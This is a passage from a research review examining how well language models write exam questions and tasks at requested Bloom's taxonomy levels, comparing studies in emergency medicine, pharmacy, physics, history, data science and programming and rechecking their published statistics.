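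Six emergency physicians with more than five years' experience in medical education reviewed both sets, first separately and then together until they agreed. They sorted the questions into four levels:

| Level | ChatGPT-4o (a) | Experts (b) | (a − b)² / (a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 47 | 28 | 4.81 |
| Understand | 37 | 28 | 1.25 |
| Apply | 13 | 26 | 4.33 |
| Analyze | 3 | 18 | 10.71 |
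| Total | 100 | 100 | 21.1 |

The two lower-order levels account for 84 of ChatGPT's questions and 56 of the experts'. The last column is a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if both writers produced the same mix. Because each set has 100 questions, each level contributes the squared difference between its two counts divided by their sum. The total is 21.1, but Law and colleagues print 14.27. The corrected total gives a p-value of about 0.0001 instead of the published 0.003. The direction of the result is unchanged, and the evidence for it is somewhat stronger than they report.

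A more serious worry is that the reviewers knew which questions came from ChatGPT. Law and colleagues did not hide this because doing so would have disrupted the college's normal procedure. Reviewers who expected shallow questions from a chatbot may have rated its questions too low or the experts' questions too high. If they only overrated the experts' questions, they would have had to do so for 17 of the 44 at Apply or Analyze before the gap in lower-order questions lost statistical significance at the 5 percent threshold. Bias on that scale seems unlikely, though a smaller bias may well have widened the gap.

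The reviewers also found factual mistakes in six of ChatGPT's questions and four of the experts'. Six of ChatGPT's questions were unrelated to emergency medicine, while none of the experts' were, and 14 were at the wrong difficulty for the exam, compared with one of the experts'. ChatGPT also repeated itself more, with 14 questions that covered the same disease as another, compared with seven of the experts'.

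ChatGPT's questions had 37 item-writing flaws and the experts' had 35, but the kinds of flaws differed. Eleven of ChatGPT's flaws were questions with several correct answers or none, compared with one of the experts'. Another twelve were clues to the answer, such as a word that appeared in both the stem and the key, and the experts' questions had none of these. The experts more often wrote ambiguous stems (15 against 3) or stems with unnecessary information (10 against 5). The reviewers also counted 24 grammar or spelling errors in the experts' questions and none in ChatGPT's. A copy editor can correct spelling and trim a stem, but noticing a second correct answer requires medical knowledge.

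After the review, the experts revised their questions, and ChatGPT revised its own after the researchers pasted in the reviewers' comments. The panel then approved both sets. Twenty-four junior doctors took ChatGPT's questions as a mock exam and, three weeks later, the experts' questions as the real one.

ChatGPT's questions were easier than the experts', with a mean difficulty index of 0.78 compared with 0.69. The mean discrimination index was 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small. But 51 percent of the experts' questions reached 0.30, the researchers' threshold for good discrimination, compared with 38 percent of ChatGPT's.

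The doctors had three more weeks to study for the real exam than for the mock exam, and more reason to try hard in it. Both differences should have raised their scores on the experts' questions, yet they scored lower on those than on ChatGPT's, so the true difference in difficulty may be larger than the one measured. The lower Bloom levels of ChatGPT's questions are not necessarily the cause, since level and difficulty are only loosely related.

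ChatGPT's set took 24.5 person-hours in total and the experts' took 96. Almost all of the difference came from writing, which took two hours with ChatGPT and 71 without it. ChatGPT's questions took 15 hours to review and four to correct, while the experts' took 17 and five. The experts spent about 43 minutes writing each question, which may be one reason more of theirs went beyond recall.

### Two pharmacy courses

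*The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions* (Klausner and Mark, 2026) describes a process closer to how an individual teacher would work than the Hong Kong study, which compared two complete sets of questions. Klausner teaches two courses in pharmaceutics, the science of preparing medicines, at a pharmacy school in Tennessee. For each lecture objective, he asked ChatGPT for twenty multiple-choice questions with five options and the correct answer. The prompt did not mention Bloom's taxonomy.

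He then selected questions, checking among other things that they were accurate and clear, had a single correct answer and seemed suitably difficult. He used about three quarters of them unchanged and usually altered only a word in the rest. They made up about 38 percent of the questions on eleven examinations, and the others came from his own question banks. Students' grades depended on 97 ChatGPT questions in 2024 and 103 in 2025, most of them the same in both years. Five came from ChatGPT-4o and the rest from ChatGPT-3.5, which was the free version at the time and is now several generations old.

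CompetencyGenie, an AI tool that labels exam questions for health courses, placed at least 96 percent of the ChatGPT questions at Remember or Understand in each course and year, and none at Evaluate or Create. It also placed between 86 and 94 percent of the instructor's questions at Remember or Understand, so the ChatGPT result is weaker evidence that ChatGPT writes shallow questions than it would be on its own. Klausner put every question from both sources at the lowest of his school's three levels, which combines knowledge and comprehension.

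The clearest difference was within the lower-order levels. In 2024 the tool labelled 61 percent of ChatGPT's questions Remember, compared with 41 percent of the instructor's, and the gap in 2025 was similar. But Klausner and Mark found no published test of the tool's accuracy, and Klausner disagreed when it labelled some of his own questions Analyze. The figures also cover only the ChatGPT questions that Klausner selected. If he passed over more demanding ones because they seemed unclear or too hard for the course, the full batches may have had a different mix of levels.

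Klausner's selection did not catch every fault. After the examinations, he reread the questions in light of students' challenges and scores. He dropped nine ChatGPT questions and four of the instructor's from the grading, even though the instructor's pool was about one and a half times as large. He accepted two answers as correct for four more ChatGPT questions, but did not have to do this for any of the instructor's. So around 12 percent of the ChatGPT questions needed a correction after students had answered them, compared with about 2 percent of the instructor's. All of them had passed a check by a subject expert looking for a single correct answer.

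Students did about equally well on the remaining questions from ChatGPT and from the instructor. Across both courses, they averaged 75 percent on ChatGPT's questions in each year, and 77 percent and then 76 percent on the instructor's. When asked which of 20 exam questions ChatGPT had written, they were right 53 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

### Outside the health professions

Both exams tested medical or pharmaceutical knowledge, with a lot of facts for a question to ask about. The civics lesson plans that Trust and colleagues collected show a similar pattern in a school subject. In August 2024 they gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot a prompt like the teachers' own for each of the 53 standards in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum, and repeated it with a request for a "highly interactive" lesson. The chatbots produced 310 plans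 containing 2,230 activities:

| Level | Share of activities |
|---|---|
| Remember | 45% |
| Understand | 21% |
| Apply | 24% |
| Analyze | 4% |
| Evaluate | 2% |
| Create | 4% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the exam results because they cover lesson activities, not test items. For example, the researchers coded a teacher's slide presentation as Remember, and most lessons contain some presentation. They ignored misleading verbs in the plans. Many activities told students to "analyze" something when they would only be explaining it.

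The default also varied between models and between parts of a lesson. Remember was the most common level for Gemini and Copilot, while Apply was the most common for ChatGPT, at 37 percent of activities. Asking Gemini for a highly interactive lesson cut Remember activities from 61 to 43 percent, but the increase was mainly in Understand and Apply. In Gemini's extension activities (optional further work), 85 percent were at Analyze or above, compared with 9 percent of its classroom activities. Part of that gap exists because Gemini often listed several ideas in one extension section and the researchers recorded only the highest level. Still, Gemini could evidently suggest higher-order work without a prompt that mentioned levels, and it did so mostly in extension activities, where teachers also tend to put such work.

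The default level was higher in computing than in the exams. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, studied an assistant built on GPT-4 that students in three university courses used in spring 2024. The assistant could end an answer with a follow-up question, and the researchers had asked for a Socratic style but not a particular level. In a sample of 300 conversations, these questions were typically at Apply, which was at or below the level of the students' own questions. The setting probably explains some of this, because more than half of all conversations were about homework, where a natural follow-up is to ask the student to use the method.

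Including example questions in the prompt can also change the default mix of levels. In *ExpertGenQA*, Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions about American railway regulations. When the prompts followed a fixed template without examples, about 39 percent of the questions were at Remember. When the prompts included questions written by experts, the mix of levels came closer to the experts' own, which was more evenly spread. However, GPT-4o also labelled the levels, and nobody tested the questions on students because they were meant to train a search system.

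*Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) tested the newest models in this group, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, which are both small versions of their model families. The models wrote 378 multiple-choice questions for data science courses. Each prompt asked for two easy, two medium and two hard questions, and the model labelled the Bloom's level of each question it wrote. The labels rose from recall for the easy questions to analysis for the hard ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between difficulty and level, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the models treated a request for a harder question as a request for a higher level.

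The students' answers did not support this. Neither the difficulty label nor the level correlated meaningfully with how many students got a question wrong, although everyone answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly, which left little variation to explain. Only the models judged the levels, so the study cannot show whether the "analysis" questions required any analysis. It is also the only one of these studies to use models from 2026, and those were small, so the level at which the strongest current models write by default remains largely unmeasured.

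### A default or a limit?

Law and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask ChatGPT for higher-order questions, and say the same of earlier studies that found mostly lower-level ones. To show that models cannot write higher-order questions, researchers would have to request them and see the model fail, but people often cite results like these as evidence. Liu and colleagues make this mistake when they use the follow-up questions one assistant asked under one set of instructions to conclude that the capabilities of language models are limited at the higher levels.

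A more direct test suggests that much of the pattern is a default. Lopiano, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting the Question*, asked ChatGPT 4.0 for 300 anatomy and embryology questions without specifying a level, and 7.7 percent were at Apply or above. When a second round of prompts asked for higher-order or challenging questions, the share rose to 41 percent of 210, but accuracy fell from 80 to 70.5 percent. Asking for realistic detail was not enough to raise the level, since 63 percent of the first-round questions described a patient and most of those required only recall or comprehension.

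When researchers name a level, models can match it much more closely. Nguyen and colleagues gave questions from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, median ratings above 4 out of 5 at most levels. The models in *From Memorization to Creation* tended to write questions above the requested levels.

The Hong Kong result still points to a real weakness. The experts wrote 44 questions at Apply or Analyze and ChatGPT wrote 16, even though ChatGPT had the same sample questions and guides. The experts also knew things the guides may not have stated, such as what the exam is for and what a junior doctor has to do in an emergency department. Law and colleagues make a similar point about tacit knowledge. A teacher who wants ChatGPT to write at the level of such experts probably has to include some of that knowledge in the prompt and specify the level.

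Human writers also have defaults, and these vary. The pharmacy instructor's questions were nearly all lower-order, as were most of the university biology questions described earlier. ChatGPT's questions look weak beside those of the Hong Kong experts but fairly ordinary beside the pharmacy instructor's. Law and colleagues suggest that the model reproduces statistical patterns in its training text. If they are right, we would expect it to lean towards recall, because so many of the questions people write ask for recall. None of these studies tested that explanation.

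## How often does a question match the level that was requested?

Naming a Bloom's level in the prompt raises the level of the questions a model writes, but they can still miss the requested level, and how often they do varies widely between experiments. In *How Good are Modern LLMs in Generating Relevant and High-Quality Questions*, Scaria, Chenna and Subramani (2024) asked GPT-4 for questions on Indian history, and experts placed 88 percent at the requested level. In *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context*, teachers placed about 37 percent of physics questions from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at the requested level. Both experiments used GPT-4, and it performed about the same as Llama in the second, so most of the gap must come from something other than the model.

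### Five models and five prompts

The largest of these experiments is the data science study by Scaria and colleagues, in which two lecturers judged every question. The researchers tested five models from 2023 (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B, Google's Palm 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on 17 topics from a graduate course, ranging from linear regression to prompt engineering. They requested one question per Bloom's level on each topic, or 102 questions per model. Doing this with five different prompts brought the total to 2,550.

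The simplest prompt gave the basic instructions, including a request for examples that Indian students would recognise. The other four also told the model to reason step by step and to act as a university instructor. They added definitions of the six levels, an expert's example question for each level, and the "skill" (which seems to mean the level's name without its definition), in different combinations.

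| Added to the basic instructions | Usable questions | Level match among usable questions | Usable and on target, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.2% | 65.4% | 46% |
| Definitions | 81.2% | 76.3% | 62% |
| Examples | 82.5% | 61.0% | 50% |
| Skill and examples | 81.4% | 72.8% | 59% |
| Skill, definitions and examples | 74.7% | 51.2% | 38% |
| All five prompts | 78.0% | 65.6% | 51% |

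A question counts as usable here if it passed both lecturers' quality checks. The paper reports that questions from the simplest prompt matched the requested level at a rate of 66.36 percent, but the results for the five models give 65.4 percent, and only that figure is consistent with the overall rate of 65.56 percent.

The prompt with definitions did best. It raised the share of questions that matched the requested level to 76.32 percent and produced more usable questions than the simplest prompt. But it also added step-by-step instructions and an instructor role, so the experiment doesn't show how much the definitions helped on their own.

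Adding example questions to the prompt gave the highest share of usable questions, 82.55 percent, but the questions matched the requested level less often than when nothing was added. The models may have imitated the surface features of the examples. *From Memorization to Creation* gives a case from the same data set in which the generated question reuses much of the example's wording but strays from the topic it should cover.

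Putting everything into one prompt did worst. Only 20 of Llama 2's 102 questions were both usable and at the requested level, and Palm 2's level match fell from 71 percent with examples alone to 37 percent. The GPT models still wrote usable questions, but GPT-3.5's level match fell from 90 percent with definitions to 59 percent. Scaria and colleagues conclude that too much information can be counterproductive and suspect that some models handle long prompts badly.

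That advice may be out of date. GPT-5, a 2025 model, labelled questions at least as well with the longest prompt Faraji and colleagues tested, which included examples and verbs, as with any shorter one. Labelling a question is a different task from writing one, but the 2023 result gives a teacher using a current model little reason to keep prompts short.

Scaria and colleagues recommend the prompt with the skill and examples. Out of 510 questions, it produced 14 fewer that were both usable and at the requested level than the definitions prompt did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both prompts did clearly better than the simplest one.

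The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of prompt. Across all five prompts, about 63 percent of the questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were usable and matched the requested level, compared with about 43 percent for each of the other three models. GPT-4 wrote slightly more usable questions than GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 matched the level slightly more often. GPT-3.5 with definitions had the best single result, with 86 of 102 questions (84 percent) both usable and at the requested level.

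The paper gives no results by level, so these figures do not show which levels were hard for the models. It says only that most of the models failed to write high-quality questions at Create. *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* cites this remark as evidence that models struggle with Create, but the original paper does not say how large the problem was.

### Physics questions in Basque, Spanish and English

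The physics experiment gives results by level, though only for prompts that aimed at higher-order thinking. The researchers took 30 physics texts for students aged 12 to 16 in the Basque Country, ten in each of three languages, and had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B write five questions about each text, using a different prompt for each question. Three prompts asked for Analyze, Evaluate or Create questions. Another used the claim-evidence-reasoning framework, in which students identify a claim, support it with evidence and explain how the two connect. The last used divergent questioning, which favours questions with many possible answers.

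Secondary teachers found about 77 percent of the 300 questions answerable and placed about half of those at Analyze, Evaluate or Create. The table shows the percentage of answerable questions from each prompt that teachers placed at each level, with the requested level in bold.

| Teachers' label | Analyze prompt | Evaluate prompt | Create prompt | Claim-evidence-reasoning prompt | Divergent prompt |
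|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Understand | 44 | 24 | 15 | 47 | 13 |
| Apply | 13 | 10 | 32 | 7 | 17 |
| Analyze | **36** | 25 | 12 | 35 | 17 |
| Evaluate | 2 | **39** | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Create | 0 | 0 | **35** | 0 | 11 |
| Higher-order in total | 38 | 65 | 53 | 42 | 70 |

The three prompts that named a Bloom's level produced questions at that level about equally often. Teachers placed 36.36 percent of the Analyze questions, 39.22 percent of the Evaluate questions and 35.29 percent of the Create questions at the requested level.

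The difference is in how many questions the teachers could label at all. Of the 60 questions requested at each level, the percentages fit whole numbers only if 55 were answerable for Analyze, 51 for Evaluate and 34 for Create. Teachers therefore judged 12 of the 60 Create questions (20 percent) to be both answerable and at the requested level, compared with 20 of 60 (33 percent) each for Analyze and Evaluate. With only 34 answerable Create questions, the 35 percent level match is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21 to 52 percent.

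Answerability may also be a harder criterion for Create questions to meet than for questions at other levels. The teachers had to decide whether students could reasonably answer from the text or from what they already knew, and a task that requires something new tends to go beyond both. One Spanish Create question asked students to design an ideal observatory for this century, including its location, equipment and technology. A teacher could reasonably judge that unanswerable for a 13-year-old or assign it as a project.

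Misses from the Analyze prompt were also mostly Understand questions, while misses from the Create prompt were mostly Apply questions. It is easy to see why a question meant for Analyze could be rated Understand. One question from the Analyze prompt asked how centripetal force and centripetal acceleration are related in the Moon's motion around the Earth. These teachers counted it as higher-order, but a judge who treats a question about a single relationship as Understand, as Larsen and colleagues do, would count it as a miss.

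The claim-evidence-reasoning prompt produced fewer higher-order questions than the Evaluate and Create prompts, and nearly half of its questions were at the Understand level. Of the Spanish questions that teachers rated higher-order, seven of eight still required students to retrieve information directly from the text. A question can use the words "claim" and "evidence" and require little more than careful reading. The divergent prompt's questions relied on imagined situations, such as what astronomy would be like today if nobody had invented the telescope.

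The divergent prompt's 70 percent is probably too high. The percentages for the five prompts imply 248 answerable questions, but the paper reports 231. Its counts by language also allow for only about 23 higher-order questions from the divergent prompt, while 70 percent implies 37. With 23, the share would be about 59 percent, lower than the Evaluate prompt's. The counts for the other four prompts agree to within one question. The paper's discussion also attributes all the Create questions to the Evaluate and divergent prompts, but its figures show that they came from the Create and divergent prompts.

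Results also varied by language. Teachers judged 64 percent of each model's Basque questions answerable, compared with 80 percent or more in Spanish and English. Among the answerable questions, about 65 percent were higher-order in English, 43 percent in Spanish and 41 percent in Basque. But each language had its own ten texts, so differences between the texts may explain some of the variation.

The models matched the requested level only 37 percent of the time across the three Bloom's prompts, but two teachers chose the same level for a question about as often. The teachers would also have used 58 percent of the answerable questions as they stood and another 36 percent after changes, even though half were not higher-order.

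### Textbooks, history and projectiles

Three studies from 2024 add other subjects. Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2024), in *How Effective is GPT-4 Turbo in Generating School-Level Questions from Textbooks*, gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from Indian school textbooks for grades 6 to 12, in subjects from history to science. One short prompt asked for a question at each of the six levels. A trained classifier then labelled 150 questions, and a teacher labelled 60. (The methods section describes five subject experts with 60 questions each, but the results describe one teacher's labels.)

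The teacher agreed with the requested level for 69 percent of the Understand questions, 67 percent of the Remember questions and 65 percent of the Create questions. The weak spot was Analyze, where the teacher moved about half the questions up to Evaluate. The classifier's results had a similar shape:

- Understand: 82 percent
- Remember: 79 percent
- Create: 65 percent
- Apply: 52 percent
- Evaluate: 40 percent
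- Analyze: at most 20 percent, since it moved 45 percent to Evaluate and 35 percent to Apply

The teacher's percentages are based on about ten questions per level, if the sample was evenly spread, so one different rating would move a percentage by about ten points. The classifier rated more questions but is less reliable. It scored 88 percent on held-out questions from its own training collection, and Faraji and colleagues found that classifiers of this kind do much worse on questions from elsewhere. By both the teacher's and the classifier's ratings, Create questions matched the requested level about as often as lower-level questions did, and much more often than Analyze questions. Create questions may be easier to recognise because they ask the student to produce something, while Analyze overlaps with the levels on either side.

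However, the teacher rated only 13 of the 60 questions high-quality, most of them meant for Remember or Understand. An automatic check for item-writing flaws passed 27, again mostly at those two levels. Maity and colleagues conclude that quality fell as the level rose, with Evaluate among the hardest levels. Their results fit the physics experiment, where Create questions matched their level as often as others but fewer of them were answerable.

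The history study used almost the same method as the data science study, with one important change. Scaria and colleagues gave each model a passage of about 450 words from a tenth-grade textbook on the Indian independence movement. They used 17 passages, one prompt and five models (Falcon 40B in place of Mistral), which made 510 questions. Two experts rated 91.56 percent of them relevant and of high quality. The overall level match was 76.53 percent, and it varied a good deal by model:

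| Model | Level match, history |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.04% |
| Palm 2 | 85.10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.04% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.73% |
| Falcon 40B | 60.00% |

These percentages were calculated more leniently than those in the data science study. They correspond to whole numbers of questions only if the researchers left out the 54 on which the two experts chose different levels, whereas the data science study counted such questions as misses. Of all 510 questions, 349 were on target, or 68 percent. That is still well above the 46 percent for the simplest data science prompt, which is the closest comparison.

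The passages may explain part of that difference, but the subject, the students' age and the experts also changed. A later section covers whether source texts help. Here too the paper gives no figures by level, but it says that most models could not write high-quality questions at Apply and Create.

Omopekunola and Kardanova (2024), in *Automatic generation of physics items with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested only the Apply level. They used four kinds of prompt to ask GPT-4 and Gemini for questions about projectile motion, then judged the questions themselves, answering yes or no on seven criteria. They judged that both models' questions matched Apply under every kind of prompt, and met all seven criteria under the most detailed one, which named the level, school grade and format.

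This is weak evidence that models write Apply questions well. The researchers tried several prompts of each kind and kept the best, and they judged level partly by verbs such as "calculate". They also describe the questions from the plainest prompt as poorly aligned with the intended level, which contradicts their ratings.

A question can match its level and still fail, as one of Gemini's did. A player must kick a ball at 20 metres per second so that it reaches a goal 30 metres away, and the student has to choose the launch angle. Gemini gives 60 degrees as the answer. With g at 10, the range is 20² × sin(2θ) / 10, which is 34.6 metres both at 60 degrees and at 30 degrees, one of the distractors. Neither angle gives 30 metres, and nothing in the question favours one over the other. The researchers marked the question down for lacking a single solution but still rated it correct.

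Side by side, the five studies look like this:

| Study | Models | Subject | Judges | Result by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaria and colleagues, data science | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B, Palm 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Graduate data science | Two lecturers | 65.56% overall; weak quality at Create, no figures |
| *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B | Secondary physics | Four teachers | Analyze 36%, Evaluate 39%, Create 35%; fewest answerable questions at Create |
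| Maity and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | School textbooks, five subjects | Teacher and classifier | Strong at Remember, Understand and Create; weak at Analyze; quality falls at higher levels |
| Scaria and colleagues, history | Falcon 40B, Llama 2 70B, Palm 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Tenth-grade Indian history | Two experts | 76.53% overall; weak quality at Apply and Create, no figures |
| Omopekunola and Kardanova | GPT-4, Gemini | Projectile motion | The two researchers | Apply only; a yes under every prompt |

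Where researchers report level match for Create, it is about as good as at other levels, and in the textbook study it is much better than at Analyze. However, a teacher would accept a smaller share of the Create questions. The common finding that models struggle with creation confuses these two results. The evidence on Apply is thinner and mixed. The history study found poor quality there, while the physics ratings showed no problem with the level.

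### Newer models

Very few studies report results for each level for models released in 2025 or 2026. The best available is the dental study by Nguyen and colleagues, who tested five chatbots in mid-2025. Each chatbot used a textbook to write 60 multiple-choice questions on head and neck anatomy, with set numbers of questions for each level. Two dentists who taught the subject scored how well each question fitted its intended level, from 1 (no alignment) to 5 (excellent). The table gives the median scores.

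| Level | Questions per model | ChatGPT-4o | Copilot Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 18 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Understand | 12 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Apply | 18 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Analyze | 6 | 3.5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Evaluate or Create | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The older pattern still appears in ChatGPT-4o (a 2024 model) and DeepSeek R1, which scored lowest at Analyze. It has largely disappeared from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Copilot Pro, for which Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference between levels. Grok 3 was weaker at Apply than at Remember but scored 5 at the top of the taxonomy. The models also differed clearly from each other at the higher levels. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 beat both ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 at Analyze.

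The dentists already knew the level when they rated each question's fit to it, so these scores are easier to earn than a level match. Each model had only six questions at Analyze and six at Evaluate or Create, so one or two odd questions can shift a median, and the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that none exists.

The bottom row also merges Evaluate with Create, although a multiple-choice question can hardly test Create. ChatGPT-4o's sample question for that row, which the dentists gave a 3, asks which of four structures a surgeon should prioritise when repairing a displaced cheekbone, so the student doesn't have to design anything.

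The 2025 thesis *Focusing on Students, not Machines* has a language model write questions from course documents for a study platform, but only at Remember, Understand and Apply, because answers at the higher levels are usually too elaborate for the platform to grade. The model chooses among those levels itself, so the thesis doesn't measure how well it writes questions at a requested level. An and Wang's test of two small 2026 models, described earlier, did not have people judge the level of the questions.

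GPT-3.5 wrote usable, on-target questions 84 percent of the time when the prompt defined the levels, so a current model can probably do at least as well on similar material. The failures of older models are a less reliable guide to current ones. Llama 2's trouble with long prompts and the poor Create questions from most 2023 models may have disappeared by now, and the dental results suggest that the gap between lower and higher levels has narrowed for some models. The dental results do not show how often the strongest models of late 2026 miss the requested level.

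Researchers could run a direct test by giving current models the prompts from the data science study, which are public, and having lecturers label the resulting questions without knowing which level was requested. They would need more questions per level than most of these studies had. For example, to detect a rise in level match at Create from 35 to 50 percent, they would need about 170 labelled Create questions from each model. They would also need to report how many questions they discarded at each level before labelling.

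## Do models aim too high as well as too low?

People often complain that generated questions fall below the requested level, and in the physics experiment they mostly did. But in two studies from 2026, models often exceeded the requested level, and in one of them the models had great trouble making tasks less demanding.

### New questions from old ones

*From Memorization to Creation* tested six models released between 2023 and early 2025. Five are small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the sixth, Spark3.5-Max, is a commercial Chinese model. Each model received existing questions and had to write a new one on the same topic and at the same Bloom level as each. The models wrote 20,700 questions: 16,872 in computer science, 2,628 in school mathematics and 1,200 in social science. All the mathematics questions were meant to be at the Apply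 level, and the paper doesn't report how many matched it, so the evidence on whether models aim too high or too low comes from the other two subjects.

The models either inferred the topic and level of the source question or were given both in the prompt. In computer science, automatic judges placed 32 to 58 percent of the usable questions at the target level. When a model missed the target, its most common error was to write a question two or more levels too high.

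| Model | Level inferred: match | Leaps, % of misses | Leaps, % of usable questions | Level stated: match | Leaps, % of misses | Leaps, % of usable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 37% | 48 | 30 | 51% | 59 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 52 | 31 | 58% | 58 | 24 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 37% | 45 | 28 | 36% | 53 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B (Chinese version) | 32% | 55 | 37 | 44% | 58 | 32 |
| InternLM3-8B | 33% | 54 | 36 | 43% | 65 | 37 |
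| Spark3.5-Max | 37% | 38 | 24 | 47% | 53 | 28 |

The paper reports leaps only as a share of misses, so the table restates them as a share of all usable questions. When the prompt stated the level, Qwen2.5-7B missed it in 41.71 percent of its usable questions. Leaps were 57.94 percent of those misses, or 24 percent of all usable questions (0.4171 × 0.5794).

This changes one of the paper's conclusions, that stating the level amplifies the upward bias. The paper highlights InternLM3-8B, whose leaps rose from 54 to 65 percent of misses. As a share of usable questions, however, its leaps rose only from 36 to 37 percent, and those of three other models fell. The clear change was that regressions, questions two or more levels too low, became rarer for all six models. InternLM3-8B's fell from 11 to 3 percent of usable questions. When the models had to infer the level, they often mistook Analyze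 and Create questions for Understand or Apply ones, which probably led them to write easier questions. Stating the level removed that mistake but left most of the leaps.

The mix of source questions does not explain the upward lean. If a judge had assigned levels at random to questions written from these sources, about 27 percent would have been leaps and 30 percent regressions.

The target levels are a bigger problem. The paper describes its examples as the work of experienced educators, but the collection it cites for computer science came from students. For *Dataset of computer science course queries from students* (Zaman, Islam and colleagues, 2024), 126 students in Bangladesh typed questions into a web application before and after class. An algorithm then scored the questions by their verbs. Where a verb belonged to several levels, the researchers used the one it was most often associated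 with, which they list as a limitation.

Suppose a student types "List the steps to reverse a linked list without using extra memory". The verb "list" puts the question at Remember, but a student who has not seen the method must work it out. A model that writes a similar question has followed its instructions, but a careful judge may place the new question at Apply or Analyze and record a leap to a higher level.

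The social science results suggest that this matters. People assigned the levels of the 100 source questions in that set by hand. When the models inferred the level, leaps were not the most common kind of miss for any model. When the prompt stated the level, leaps were the most common for three of the six models and tied for first with one-level misses for two more. The subject also differed, so the verb labels may not be the only reason.

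Some of the leaps may also be the judges' mistakes. The printed judging prompts cover topic, repetition, clarity and answerability but not Bloom's level, so it is unclear how the judges assigned one. The paper's comparison with human annotators does not settle this. For four of the twelve sets of social science questions, the printed percentages fit only one possible number of misses, which gives a level match of 23, 32, 38 and 40 percent. The judges' reported agreement with the annotators on the same sets was 25, 27, 36 and 38 percent. Figures this close suggest that the annotators' labels were simply the levels of the source questions, in which case the comparison does not test the judges. If the annotators did label the new questions, they must have put most of them at the target level, and many of the leaps were the judges' mistakes.

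### Tasks rewritten up and down

Zhang and Rayz tested whether models could change the level of an existing task. They took 2,520 programming tasks from three public test sets: 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, 880 contest-style puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 500 reported faults in real software from SWE-Bench-Verified. Two models with the same architecture rewrote every task four times. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct is a general model from 2025, and Qwen3-Coder-Next is a 2026 model specialised for code.

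Two of the prompts asked for a harder or an easier task without mentioning Bloom's taxonomy. The other two asked for a higher level (Evaluate or Create) or a lower one (Remember or Understand). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the tasks before and after rewriting.

| Request | General model: mean change in level | In requested zone | Coder model: mean change in level | In requested zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
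| Harder | +1.76 | no zone set | +1.58 | no zone set |
| Easier | +0.19 | no zone set | +0.72 | no zone set |
| Higher level | +2.15 | 79.2% | +1.50 | 63.4% |
| Lower level | −0.13 | 29.2% | +0.10 | 25.1% |

When the general model was asked to raise the BigCodeBench tasks, 97.9 percent reached the high zone, but when it was asked to lower them, only 24.6 percent reached the low zone. Lowering should have been easier. Raising moved the tasks up 2.92 levels on average, and no task can end above level 6, so the originals must have averaged 3.08 or less, which is about Apply. Apply is one level from the low zone and two from the high zone.

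The results varied a great deal between test sets. The general model lowered 78.6 percent of the software faults into the requested zone but only 7.2 percent of the contest puzzles. Two of the paper's examples suggest why. One software task asks the student to fix a program that rejects commands in lowercase, and the report of the fault states what should happen instead. The model's rewrite asks what should happen, so the student can answer from the text, and the judge moved it from Apply to Understand. (The rewrite also prints the answer under the question.)

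The puzzle example starts with three cards marked a, b and c in some order. The student has to determine whether at most one swap of two cards can produce the order abc. The rewritten question asks which of several arrangements can become abc after one swap. It is shorter but still requires reasoning about swaps, and the judge moved it up from Apply to Analyze. A teacher might disagree, because the student can now try the swaps on paper instead of writing a program.

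The prompts may have made lowering harder than necessary. They required the models to output an unchecked first draft, written as a problem description with up to two examples of input and output. That format suits a programming task better than a recall question.

If a task's level rises when a model is asked for an easier one, the model has not necessarily failed, since a task can be easier and still sit at a higher level. Zhang and Rayz did not measure difficulty, so we can't tell whether the tasks became easier for students. Other evidence suggests that models also control difficulty poorly. *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gave a model sample questions at three difficulty levels and asked for new ones at a chosen level. Seventy-seven question-answering programs then answered the new questions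 in place of students. The requested difficulty did not correlate with the measured difficulty.

Zhang and Rayz also examined the words the models added to infer their strategies. To raise the level of software faults, the general model added words such as "design", "refactor" and "strategy", while the coder model relied on words about inspecting existing code, such as "behavior" and "evaluate". Neither had a consistent vocabulary for simplifying. When asked for a lower level, the models mostly added neutral words such as "given" and "following", which change how a task looks more than what it requires.

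They then examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt. The activations for "harder" and "easier" differed more clearly in the general model than in the coder model, but they overlapped heavily in both. The clearer difference may be related to the general model's slightly better control, but the researchers did not test whether one causes the other.

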